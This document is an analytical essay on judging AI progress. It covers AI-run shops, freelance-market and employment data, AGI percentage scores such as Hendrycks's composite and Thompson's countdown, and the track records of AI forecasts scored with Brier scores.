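After about a month, a Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona had taken $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Setup costs could have explained that, but *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still not making a profit on 12 November. Most days it has fewer than 10 purchases, and on many days Mona costs at least as much to run as the café takes. That comparison makes the AI look worse than it is, because the café's main problem is that it has hardly any customers. If a purchase averages $7, ten of them bring in $70, and a human manager would cost far more than that per day.

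The San Francisco shop, run by a Claude-based agent called Luna, has also lost money. Its bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relays an account of a September visit, when the shop had no customers. In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, so Luna doesn't run the shop entirely unsupervised.

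Many new cafés fail under human managers too, and two businesses are too few to tell bad management from a bad location. A fair comparison would give human managers the same budgets and similar premises. The mistakes are informative even without that comparison, because a manager that forgets orders and policies lacks the lasting memory that continual learning is meant to provide. Wiblin thinks Luna is decent at daily operations but much weaker at long-term strategy.

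Office work shows a similar pattern. Hong found that no model met Epoch AI's employee standard. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, Fable 5 got everything right in about 3% of tasks. Fable 5.2 later scored 66.1% on the marking criteria of an updated version, but that isn't the share of tasks it got entirely right.

### What clients and employers have done

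Most projects in the Remote Labor Index came from freelancers on Upwork, so that market allows a rough comparison of AI's ability with its use. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of nearly 2.3 million Upwork contracts up to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. The best published score on the index was about 4% in the spring. So clients had stopped buying some of this work before agents could complete many whole projects, probably because clients could do small jobs themselves with a chatbot.

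AI adoption can be quick in the freelance market because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the job, as Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) points out. Upwork has acknowledged that AI is hurting contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. The kind of work in demand is also changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

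Job postings on Upwork could therefore provide an early check on Fable 5.2's score. If agents can now do 41% of such projects for less money, postings for work such as 3D modelling and video should fall noticeably during 2027. If they don't, either the index overstates what clients will accept or adoption is slow even where it should be easy.

AI companies' revenue shows that customers find the models valuable. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, and Wiblin expected Anthropic and OpenAI together to pass $200 billion by the end of the year. But revenue depends on price as well as ability. If an agent did a $200 job for $2, the AI company would receive only 1% of what the client used to pay. A company could also keep its strongest model for its own research and earn nothing from it directly. Conversely, a billion people paying for a mediocre assistant would produce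 enormous revenue, but this would bring superintelligence closer only by funding more chips and research.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired, and names AI only as a possible cause.

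These results suggest that AI may be hurting beginners most, which would fit the fall in entry-level projects on Upwork. But they can't show how capable the best AI is, because fairly weak AI can remove jobs that consist of simple tasks, and much stronger AI might remove none if demand grows. For example, if AI halves the time a lawyer needs to review a contract and clients order twice as many reviews, the number of lawyers stays the same.

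### Selling a whole job, with the risk

A company could provide much clearer evidence by selling whole jobs done by its agents. The agents would work unsupervised for less than a person costs, and the company would pay for any damage their mistakes caused.

Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year, and an agent that could do the job costs $10,000 a year to run. The agent's provider agrees to cover any damage it causes. If the agent has a 2% chance each year of making a $500,000 error, the expected damage is $10,000 a year, so the provider could break even by charging $20,000. If the chance is 20%, the provider would have to charge $110,000, which is more than the bookkeeper's pay. A low price that includes liability shows how reliable the provider thinks its agent is. It also removes much of the customer's reason to wait, so poor sales at that price would be good evidence of slow adoption.

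Investors might fund a provider that underpriced the risk of damage to win customers, so an independent insurer should cover that risk at a public premium. To stop the provider from choosing only easy jobs, an outside body could draw 200 remote vacancies at random, including ones that involve clients and colleagues, and fill half with agents and half with people for a year. The cost of any human help would count against the agents. At the end of the year, the employers would say whether they wanted to renew.

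If employers renewed contracts for the agents as often as for people and paid less for them, critics could no longer say that AI can do only well-defined parts of a job. If no insurer would cover the agents at a competitive premium, supporters would struggle to blame slow adoption, at least for jobs that the law allows an agent to do. Supporters could still be right that an AI company will automate its own research first, because it can check the work itself and doesn't need an insurer or a customer.

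## What published percentages count

In October 2025, one published figure for progress towards AGI was 57% and another was 95%. Each is one quantity divided by another, and most of the difference between them comes from what their creators chose to count.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

The lower figure is GPT-5's score in *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities they score from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points, split among narrower skills.

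| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The numerator is the points a grader awards by hand, and different graders could reasonably award different totals. The denominator is 100 points, the score of someone who has mastered every task. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a person a "highly proficient" well-educated individual, but they didn't measure how many well-educated adults would get full marks. If a typical well-educated adult scored 85, GPT-5 would have about two-thirds of that person's points.

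Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If storing new memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. It would score 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each. The weights within each ability are just as debatable. Planning is worth one point, the same as judging simple patterns in music, while transcribing speech is worth four.

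The total is also of little use for judging coding agents. Programming isn't one of the ten abilities. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 would not have raised the total. Even 100% would fall well short of superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define separately.

Later models seem to have no published scores. The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's existing results aren't enough to calculate a score, because some proposed components of general intelligence had not been tested on it directly when AGI Society reviewed the evidence in September. The 57% therefore measures a model more than a year old and is a poor guide to what today's agents lack.

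The abilities used to describe people may not describe AI. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so you can learn something about a person from a single total. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that one underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models on a set of four benchmarks in 2023–2024. That share fell to 64% once reasoning models arrived, so a single number now leaves out much more of the difference between models.

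The same paper distinguishes describing test results from predicting anything else. A score of 57% can accurately describe how GPT-5 did on these tasks, but using it to predict how well a model would do a job requires evidence from that job or something very similar.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score could mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile. Their example is an AI that scores 90% but can't store new memories, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. Grouping the abilities can hide the same weakness. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) places memory storage in a "crystallized" group with knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and retrieval. GPT-5 averages 66% across those five abilities, even though it scores zero on memory storage.

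### How to average a zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the points at all, because an ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. The alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable strictness. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores written as fractions, then

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of *M*(*p*) over every *p* from −1 to 1. On the same data, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point above the current figure in *A Definition of AGI*.

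Multiplying has an awkward consequence, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Fourati therefore replaces any score below 0.000001 with that number, which acts as a floor. To see how much the choice matters, take an AI with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth:

| How the ten scores are combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% |
| Geometric mean, floor of 0.01 | 63% |
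| Geometric mean, floor of 0.000001 | 25% |
| Geometric mean, floor of 0.000000000001 | 6% |
| Geometric mean, no floor | 0% |

The AI is the same in every row. Fourati suggests treating the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect, but a test would need millions of questions to distinguish 0.000001 from zero. A floor of 0.01 is more realistic for a test with a hundred questions, and it would raise GPT-5's coherence score from 24% to about 36%.

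The result also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% on reasoning about new problems but zero on one of the five skills within that ability, working out an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the five skills, GPT-5's reasoning score drops to 19%. Splitting abilities further would probably expose more zeros and lower the score again, even though the model hadn't changed.

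Fourati is right that one missing ability can ruin an otherwise excellent system, but the measure treats all ten abilities as equally indispensable. A deaf adult with full marks on everything except hearing would get a coherence score of about 38%, and nobody would conclude that deaf people lack general intelligence. Being unable to form new memories is a much more serious handicap than deafness in most work. To measure bottlenecks well, researchers would first have to establish which abilities are bottlenecks for which kinds of work.

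Fourati cites as outside support that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's designers decide how hard it is, and scores on easier puzzles would have matched the ordinary average instead. Scores on the next version of that benchmark rose from below 1% to 81% in nine months.

The coherence score can jump almost as quickly. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that improves only at storing memories, from 0% to 30%. Its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, while its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 55%. If the coherence score fairly reflects how general intelligence grows, a score of 24% does not mean that three-quarters of the work remains.

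### Thompson's countdown

The 95% comes from *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, whose endpoint is AI that matches an average person, including in physical skills. Thompson keeps a dated log of AI news, decides which developments count and assigns the points himself. The page gives no rule for how many points a development is worth.

| Date | Countdown | Development credited |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 |
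| December 2024 | 88% | OpenAI's reasoning model o3 |
| March 2025 | 92% | Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics |
| November 2025 | 96% | Nested Learning, a design for models that keep learning |
| September 2026 | 99% | A humanoid robot that tidies living rooms, folds towels and makes beds in 30 unfamiliar homes |

Thompson says the last 1% depends on a demonstration of multi-step physical assembly, such as building IKEA furniture. AI can already do much of the reasoning involved. In an Epoch AI test using photographs of furniture being built, GPT-6 Astra got 80% right when asked to find mistakes or give the next step. Fitting the parts together is harder. In hardware tests also cited in the log, insertion to within a millimetre, which dowels and cam locks need, succeeded only 10% of the time.

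No single machine has reached 99%. Thompson counts abilities shown by different systems, so one robot can qualify for touch, another for making beds, and a language model for reasoning. Combining these abilities in one system might be easy or might be most of the remaining work. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, score one model at a time.

The percentages don't closely match the page's own milestones either. Thompson put truthfulness at around 50% and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen at around 80%. The countdown reached 50% in June 2023 and 81% in September 2024, but his table of average human abilities marks both tasks as not achieved until 2026, although a log entry from September 2024 credits a robot with making the coffee. By that table, truthfulness had still not been achieved when the countdown stood at 96%.

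The countdown is nearly useless for judging coding agents. Thompson recorded no change for GPT-6 Astra's release because he was waiting for progress in learning, dexterity and the senses. The countdown also hasn't been a good guide so far to when it will finish. Readers who extended its trend in 2023 got completion dates from January 2025 to October 2026, all of which have passed.

Thompson objects that *A Definition of AGI* sets its target too high, relies on a disputed theory of intelligence and leaves out physical skills. The first two objections are partly justified, since full marks require mastery of every task and other psychologists have criticised the theory. The third can't explain why his figure is so much higher, because adding physical skills would probably have lowered GPT-5's score. Memory explains more of the gap. Thompson's table includes recalling about seven items, which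 AI could do years ago, but has no row for storing new long-term memories, for which *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 zero.

### A checklist for superintelligence

Thompson (2024) keeps a separate list for superintelligence, *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*. He defines superintelligence as expert human performance in practically any field, and marks each of 50 things to expect from it as not achieved, partially achieved or achieved.

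The list goes far beyond the definition. It includes a first major mathematical proof and an AI-run company worth $1 billion, but also money losing its value, people using every planet in the solar system, and travel faster than light. No human expert can do the last, and as far as physicists know, it is impossible. If each item counted for 2%, AI might never reach 100%, however intelligent it became.

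Many of the other items depend on people's choices. A billion humanoid robots in homes would require factories and customers, and a ban on human driving would require a law. An AI far beyond the best humans could exist in a data centre before most of the items on the list had happened. Some robots and policies could also arrive without superintelligence.

The individual items are also hard to judge. In November 2026, Thompson logged an apparent discovery by AI agents of an unrecorded Maya site in Mexico, then withdrew it because researchers had already mapped the site in 2025. Such cases are a good reason to keep a public log with corrections, as he does. The list is more useful as a record of what AI has done than any percentage calculated from it.

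### Asking experts how far they have come

The economist Robin Hanson used a simpler method, asking AI experts over several years how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. He reported in *The Age of Em* (2016) that they typically answered 5–10%, and that most had seen no acceleration. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

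Hanson's question was better than most because it fixed a starting point, 20 years earlier, and an endpoint, human ability in one subfield. He also asked experts about work they knew well instead of having them guess about AI as a whole. But the question gave no way to ensure that one expert's 10% represented as much progress as another's, or that the first 10% represented as much as the last.

The extrapolation has proved inaccurate. At the old pace, AI would have covered another 2.5–5% of the distance in a decade. Instead, it went from well below good human performance to matching or exceeding it in translation, games and much of mathematics. Physical skills have improved more slowly, but even there an estimate of several centuries now looks much too long.

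The experts may have described the past accurately, but their answers were a poor basis for a forecast because the remaining distance depended on methods that weren't yet known to work. Someone working on translation in 2005 might have expected to need separate advances in grammar, idiom and common sense. Large neural networks trained on huge amounts of text improved all three together, so the remaining distance was much shorter than it had looked. It can also be longer than it looks, if a method that has worked well can't get all the way to the goal.

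### Counting tasks

Economists usually count tasks instead of abilities. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, for example, measured the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, weighting each task by its economic value. One advantage over listing abilities is that people already pay for tasks, so the author can base the weights on that pay instead of inventing them.

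The meaning of "can do" still matters. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the American economy. He then assumed that using AI would be profitable within ten years for only about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. The 20% figure is closer to a measure of ability and the 4.6% figure to a forecast of use, but a headline writer could describe either as the share of work that AI can do.

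The weights also change as AI spreads. Suppose people spend $100 on a set of tasks, and AI takes over tasks that used to cost $60 and does them for $6. AI then does 60% of the work measured at the old prices, but 13% ($6 of $46) at the new ones. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who switches between them could report that AI had advanced or retreated when its abilities hadn't changed.

Task shares are much more useful for questions about jobs and growth than for questions about superintelligence, because the list of tasks comes from the existing economy. AI that did every task on the list would score 100% whether it matched today's workers or far exceeded them. Work that no person can do isn't on the list. Automating AI research might also barely change the figure, because AI research is a tiny share of the economy's tasks.

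### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid most of these problems by not calculating a total. Their framework also has ten parts, which only partly overlap with the ten in *A Definition of AGI*. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking). It treats mathematics as a kind of knowledge and problem solving, not a separate part, and speed as something to measure alongside all ten.

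For each part, the AI and a large sample of adults would do the same private tests under the same conditions. The result is the percentage of the sample that the AI beats. An AI might beat 95% of the sample at reasoning and 10% at learning, and the profile would show both numbers. This method only requires ranking the AI and the adults on each part, so nobody has to decide how many points of reasoning make up for a missing point of learning.

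A profile still involves some arbitrary choices. Someone must combine many tests into one score for reasoning, and the method could change how the AI ranks against people. The same gain in score also changes a percentile more near the average than at the extremes. If adults average 50 out of 100 on a test and about two-thirds of them score between 45 and 55, an AI that improves from 50 to 55 passes a third of the population. Improving from 90 to 95 would pass practically nobody, although those five points might be harder to gain.

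The larger problem is that the framework has no results yet. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published profiles for hypothetical systems only. They found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers. Learning and metacognition directly affect whether agents can retain new skills and notice their own errors. For now, a total that includes them would have to rely on weak tests or guesswork.

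Percentiles also stop at the top of the human range. An AI that narrowly beat everyone in the sample on all ten parts would have the same profile as one that beat them by a wide margin. The framework could show that an AI had caught up with people, but measuring how far it had surpassed them would need another kind of test.

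## How to test a claim about remaining progress

Readers without time to check a published percentage line by line can find most of its weaknesses by asking eight questions. Most of these questions also apply to claims that have no number.

### Eight questions to ask

1. Could outsiders agree that AI had reached the endpoint? If they couldn't, nobody could ever show that the claim was wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes a crude question that passes, from a tournament held in 2022: will the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirm by 2030 that AGI exists? It tests one man's opinion, but anyone can look up the answer. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* fails, because Thompson's table of human abilities ticks furniture assembly as achieved in 2026, while his log still treats it as the missing 1%.

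2. What is zero? A share of a distance means nothing without a starting point. Robin Hanson's survey passes, since it asked experts about progress over the previous 20 years. "Coding agents are 90% of the way" fails if the speaker can't say whether the count began with the first computer or with GPT-4. A score of zero on a test isn't automatically a good starting point either because, as Lewis points out, it seldom means a complete lack of ability.

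3. What does one point represent? Points add up to a distance only if they are all the same size. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates in years of human work pass, because a year is as long at the end as at the start. Thompson's points fail. In 2022 a single DeepMind model, Gato, moved the countdown from 31% to 39%, whereas the humanoid robot that tidied 30 unfamiliar homes moved it by one point. It is hard to believe that Gato was eight times as big a step.

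4. Can strength in one ability hide the absence of another? A driving test passes, since the examiner will fail a candidate who parks perfectly but drives through a red light. An ordinary average fails, since it gives 90% to an AI that has full marks on nine abilities and no memory. Authors can fix this by publishing the separate scores or setting a minimum for each.

5. Does the figure survive other reasonable weights? Whoever chooses the weights has partly chosen the answer. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, they got 58–66% of the predicted pace by averaging over categories of prediction, but 75–84% by averaging over individual predictions, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Their claim that progress was slower than the scenario passes, since it holds either way. The exact figure of 65% doesn't.

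6. Did the author fix the rules before the results came in? Otherwise the target can move to wherever AI happens to be. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. It passes because it also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. Thompson's last 1% fails. In October he wrote that it rested on one demonstration of assembly, but that month he also called learning without forgetting one of the last missing pieces. In November he added that sensing temperature and texture was still open.

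7. Does it predict anything that could turn out false? GPT-5's score of 57% is compatible with whatever happens next year. The *AI 2027* scenario passes, because it had the leading AI company earning $55 billion a year by 2026, and anyone can compare that with the companies' revenue.

8. Who gains from it? People who profit from a claim today and lose nothing if it fails have little reason to be careful. Marcus and Brundage pass, since each will pay if he is wrong, and Huang's announcement fails. But a motive isn't evidence about the claim itself, and guessing at motives can backfire. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which many people expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because of the scrutiny that would follow. The median forecast was 62%, and the best reported score was 82%.

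### Why a percentage is not a date

The countdown to AGI stood at 92% in March 2025, 96% in November 2025 and 99% in September 2026, a gain of seven points in 18 months. If that pace held, the last point would take under three months, and the countdown would reach 100% around the start of December 2026.

Projecting the amount that remains gives a different answer. The remainder fell from 8% to 1% in 18 months, halving every six months. If it keeps halving, 0.5% will remain in March 2027 and 0.25% in September 2027, and it will never reach zero, though a counter that rounds to whole numbers would show 100% from the spring of 2027. We can't tell from the past figures which pattern is right, because Thompson's own figure for November 2025 was about midway between the straight line's 95.1% and the halving curve's 96.8%.

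Both patterns assume that the last point resembles the earlier ones. If it needs a discovery that nobody has made yet, such as a way for robot hands to fit dowels reliably, the earlier gains don't indicate whether the discovery will take a month or 20 years.

A percentage can be converted into a date if it compares speeds. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, calculates that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in early 2028 at 60%. This works because the scenario gives a date for each step, but the calculation still assumes that the pace won't change.

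### Dated probabilities

A forecaster can give the probability that a named event will happen by a named date instead of a percentage of the distance. Brendan Halstead did this in the same update. His model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens, neither of which a countdown can represent.

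The events should be ones that people can observe. An invented forecaster might publish something like this:

| Milestone | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot builds an unfamiliar chest of drawers from the printed manual in 8 of 10 homes | 65% | 90% |
| Specialists accept agents' work on at least 80% of randomly drawn three-month research projects | 40% | 75% |
| Research programmes chosen by AI beat experienced researchers' in at least 20 of 30 areas | 15% | 55% |

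The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score. If *p* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score over *N* questions is

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Exaggerating your confidence makes your expected score worse. If you believe something is 70% likely and say so, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, compared with 0.30 if you say 100%.

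The survey that Epoch AI describes provides a real case. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025, and OpenAI raised all three of these:

| Risk rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

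The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from one question, on which forecasters underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise. Three questions are far too few to show that these forecasters lacked skill.

A fourth question, about persuasion, had a median forecast of 40%. The organisers discarded it because OpenAI abolished that category in April 2025. If they had counted it as a "no", the average would have been 0.23, and the forecasters would have beaten the coin toss. The rules should therefore cover what happens when a question can no longer be resolved. This may soon happen to a question about time horizons. At the scenario's pace, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and METR has very few human timings for tasks that long.

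Forecasts for the same milestone by 2028 and by 2032 will tend to succeed or fail together, so they shouldn't count as two independent results. A useful forecasting record needs many different milestones.

### How earlier AI forecasts did

The largest errors on record come from people who expected AI to improve too slowly. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting world events. By 2025, four of its questions about AI performance had answers. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst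 possible score of 1.

Experts were still cautious three years later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Claude models proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, a year later. The forecast wasn't exactly wrong, since it rated success by 2040 as more likely than not, but spread evenly over 15 years it comes to only 4% a year.

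Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast, which estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparison with the brain, shows how one wrong number can ruin a careful model. According to a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted by a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's review, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the true figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement and 200% to a 243-fold improvement. The 30% came mainly from a study of one old image-recognition task, on which researchers had already found the easy gains.

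Forecasters can also overestimate technological progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

People who follow AI closely have done better, though they have erred in both directions. Half of the 421 respondents to the 2025 survey expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

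| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

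Even this unusually bullish group expected only about half the revenue the companies earned. They overestimated coding scores and how worried the public would become.

At first, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. Overall progress was graded at 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at roughly 70–90%. These grades aren't strictly comparable because the August one left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench prediction that had lowered the earlier grade.

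The direction of the error can also change quickly. In August the group judged that AI's speedup of software research was well behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Most of that change depends on one estimate for one company, so it could reverse again.

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Even so, a good check on any expert's date is to compare it with the date the trend alone would give and ask why the expert departs from it.

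A good short-term record also does little to show who is right about the long term. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on risks by 2100. In the 2025 survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about superintelligence, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Questions that distinguish between them have to cover the disputed steps, such as agents choosing research programmes or learning a new trade.

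Forecasting records are hard to interpret when the predictions have no probabilities attached. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if the predictions were long shots and very poor if they were near-certainties, and a list without probabilities doesn't show which they were.

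### Four claims compared

| Question | AGI composite score: 57% | Personal countdown: 99% | OpenAI's "research intern" | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders agree on the endpoint? | Partly, since people award the marks | Partly, since the table and log conflict | No, it has no required success rate | Partly, since a company's preference is hard to observe |
| What is zero? | No marks on any task | Unclear | Not needed | Not needed |
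| What is one point? | A hundredth of the marks, not of the distance | Whatever Thompson decides | Not needed | Not needed |
| Can strength hide an absence? | In the total, but not in the profile | Yes, across different machines | No, it covers only well-defined tasks | No, it requires the whole job |
| Does it survive other weights? | 44% to 74% | No weights to vary | Depends on which tasks count | Dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 |
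| Did the rules come first? | Only for later models | No | The date did, but it has no pass mark | Yes, except for what counts as a slowdown |
| Could it turn out false? | No | Hardly, since it has no date | Yes, the next goal is due by March 2028 | Yes, by the end of 2027 |
| Who gains? | Nobody obvious | Thompson, who sells a newsletter and advice | OpenAI | A group that wants a pause |

The composite score is most useful for diagnosing weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues published every part of it, so readers can try other weights, or accept the zero for storing memories without accepting the total. Thompson's countdown is worth reading for its log, which has dates, links and a named task that AI must still perform, but the percentages add nothing to it.

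OpenAI deserves credit for announcing a goal and a date about a year ahead, as The Information reported at the time, and for publishing evidence on how much help its agents still need. But OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the goal, and it defined the intern by the kind of task it can do, without saying how often it must succeed. To measure success rates, OpenAI had an AI classify researchers' sessions and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The March 2028 goal would be much easier to judge if OpenAI named the tasks, the pass mark and an outside judge before then.

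The AI Futures forecast does best on most of the questions, and its misses are published. But it isn't stable. In February 2026 Eli Lifland's median for full automation of coding was in the early 2030s, and by November he thought a superhuman researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. That change is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it is also a reason to expect more large revisions.

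The other weakness is that Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so nobody can score the forecast if one happens. Before August the group hadn't settled whether its dates allowed for slowdowns, and some members had assumed the opposite of what its documents implied. Anyone who needs a forecast of what will happen has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a slowdown, and the researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without one and a 10% chance with one. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%. The forecaster would also have to define a slowdown in advance, including whether a two-week pause like OpenAI's would count.
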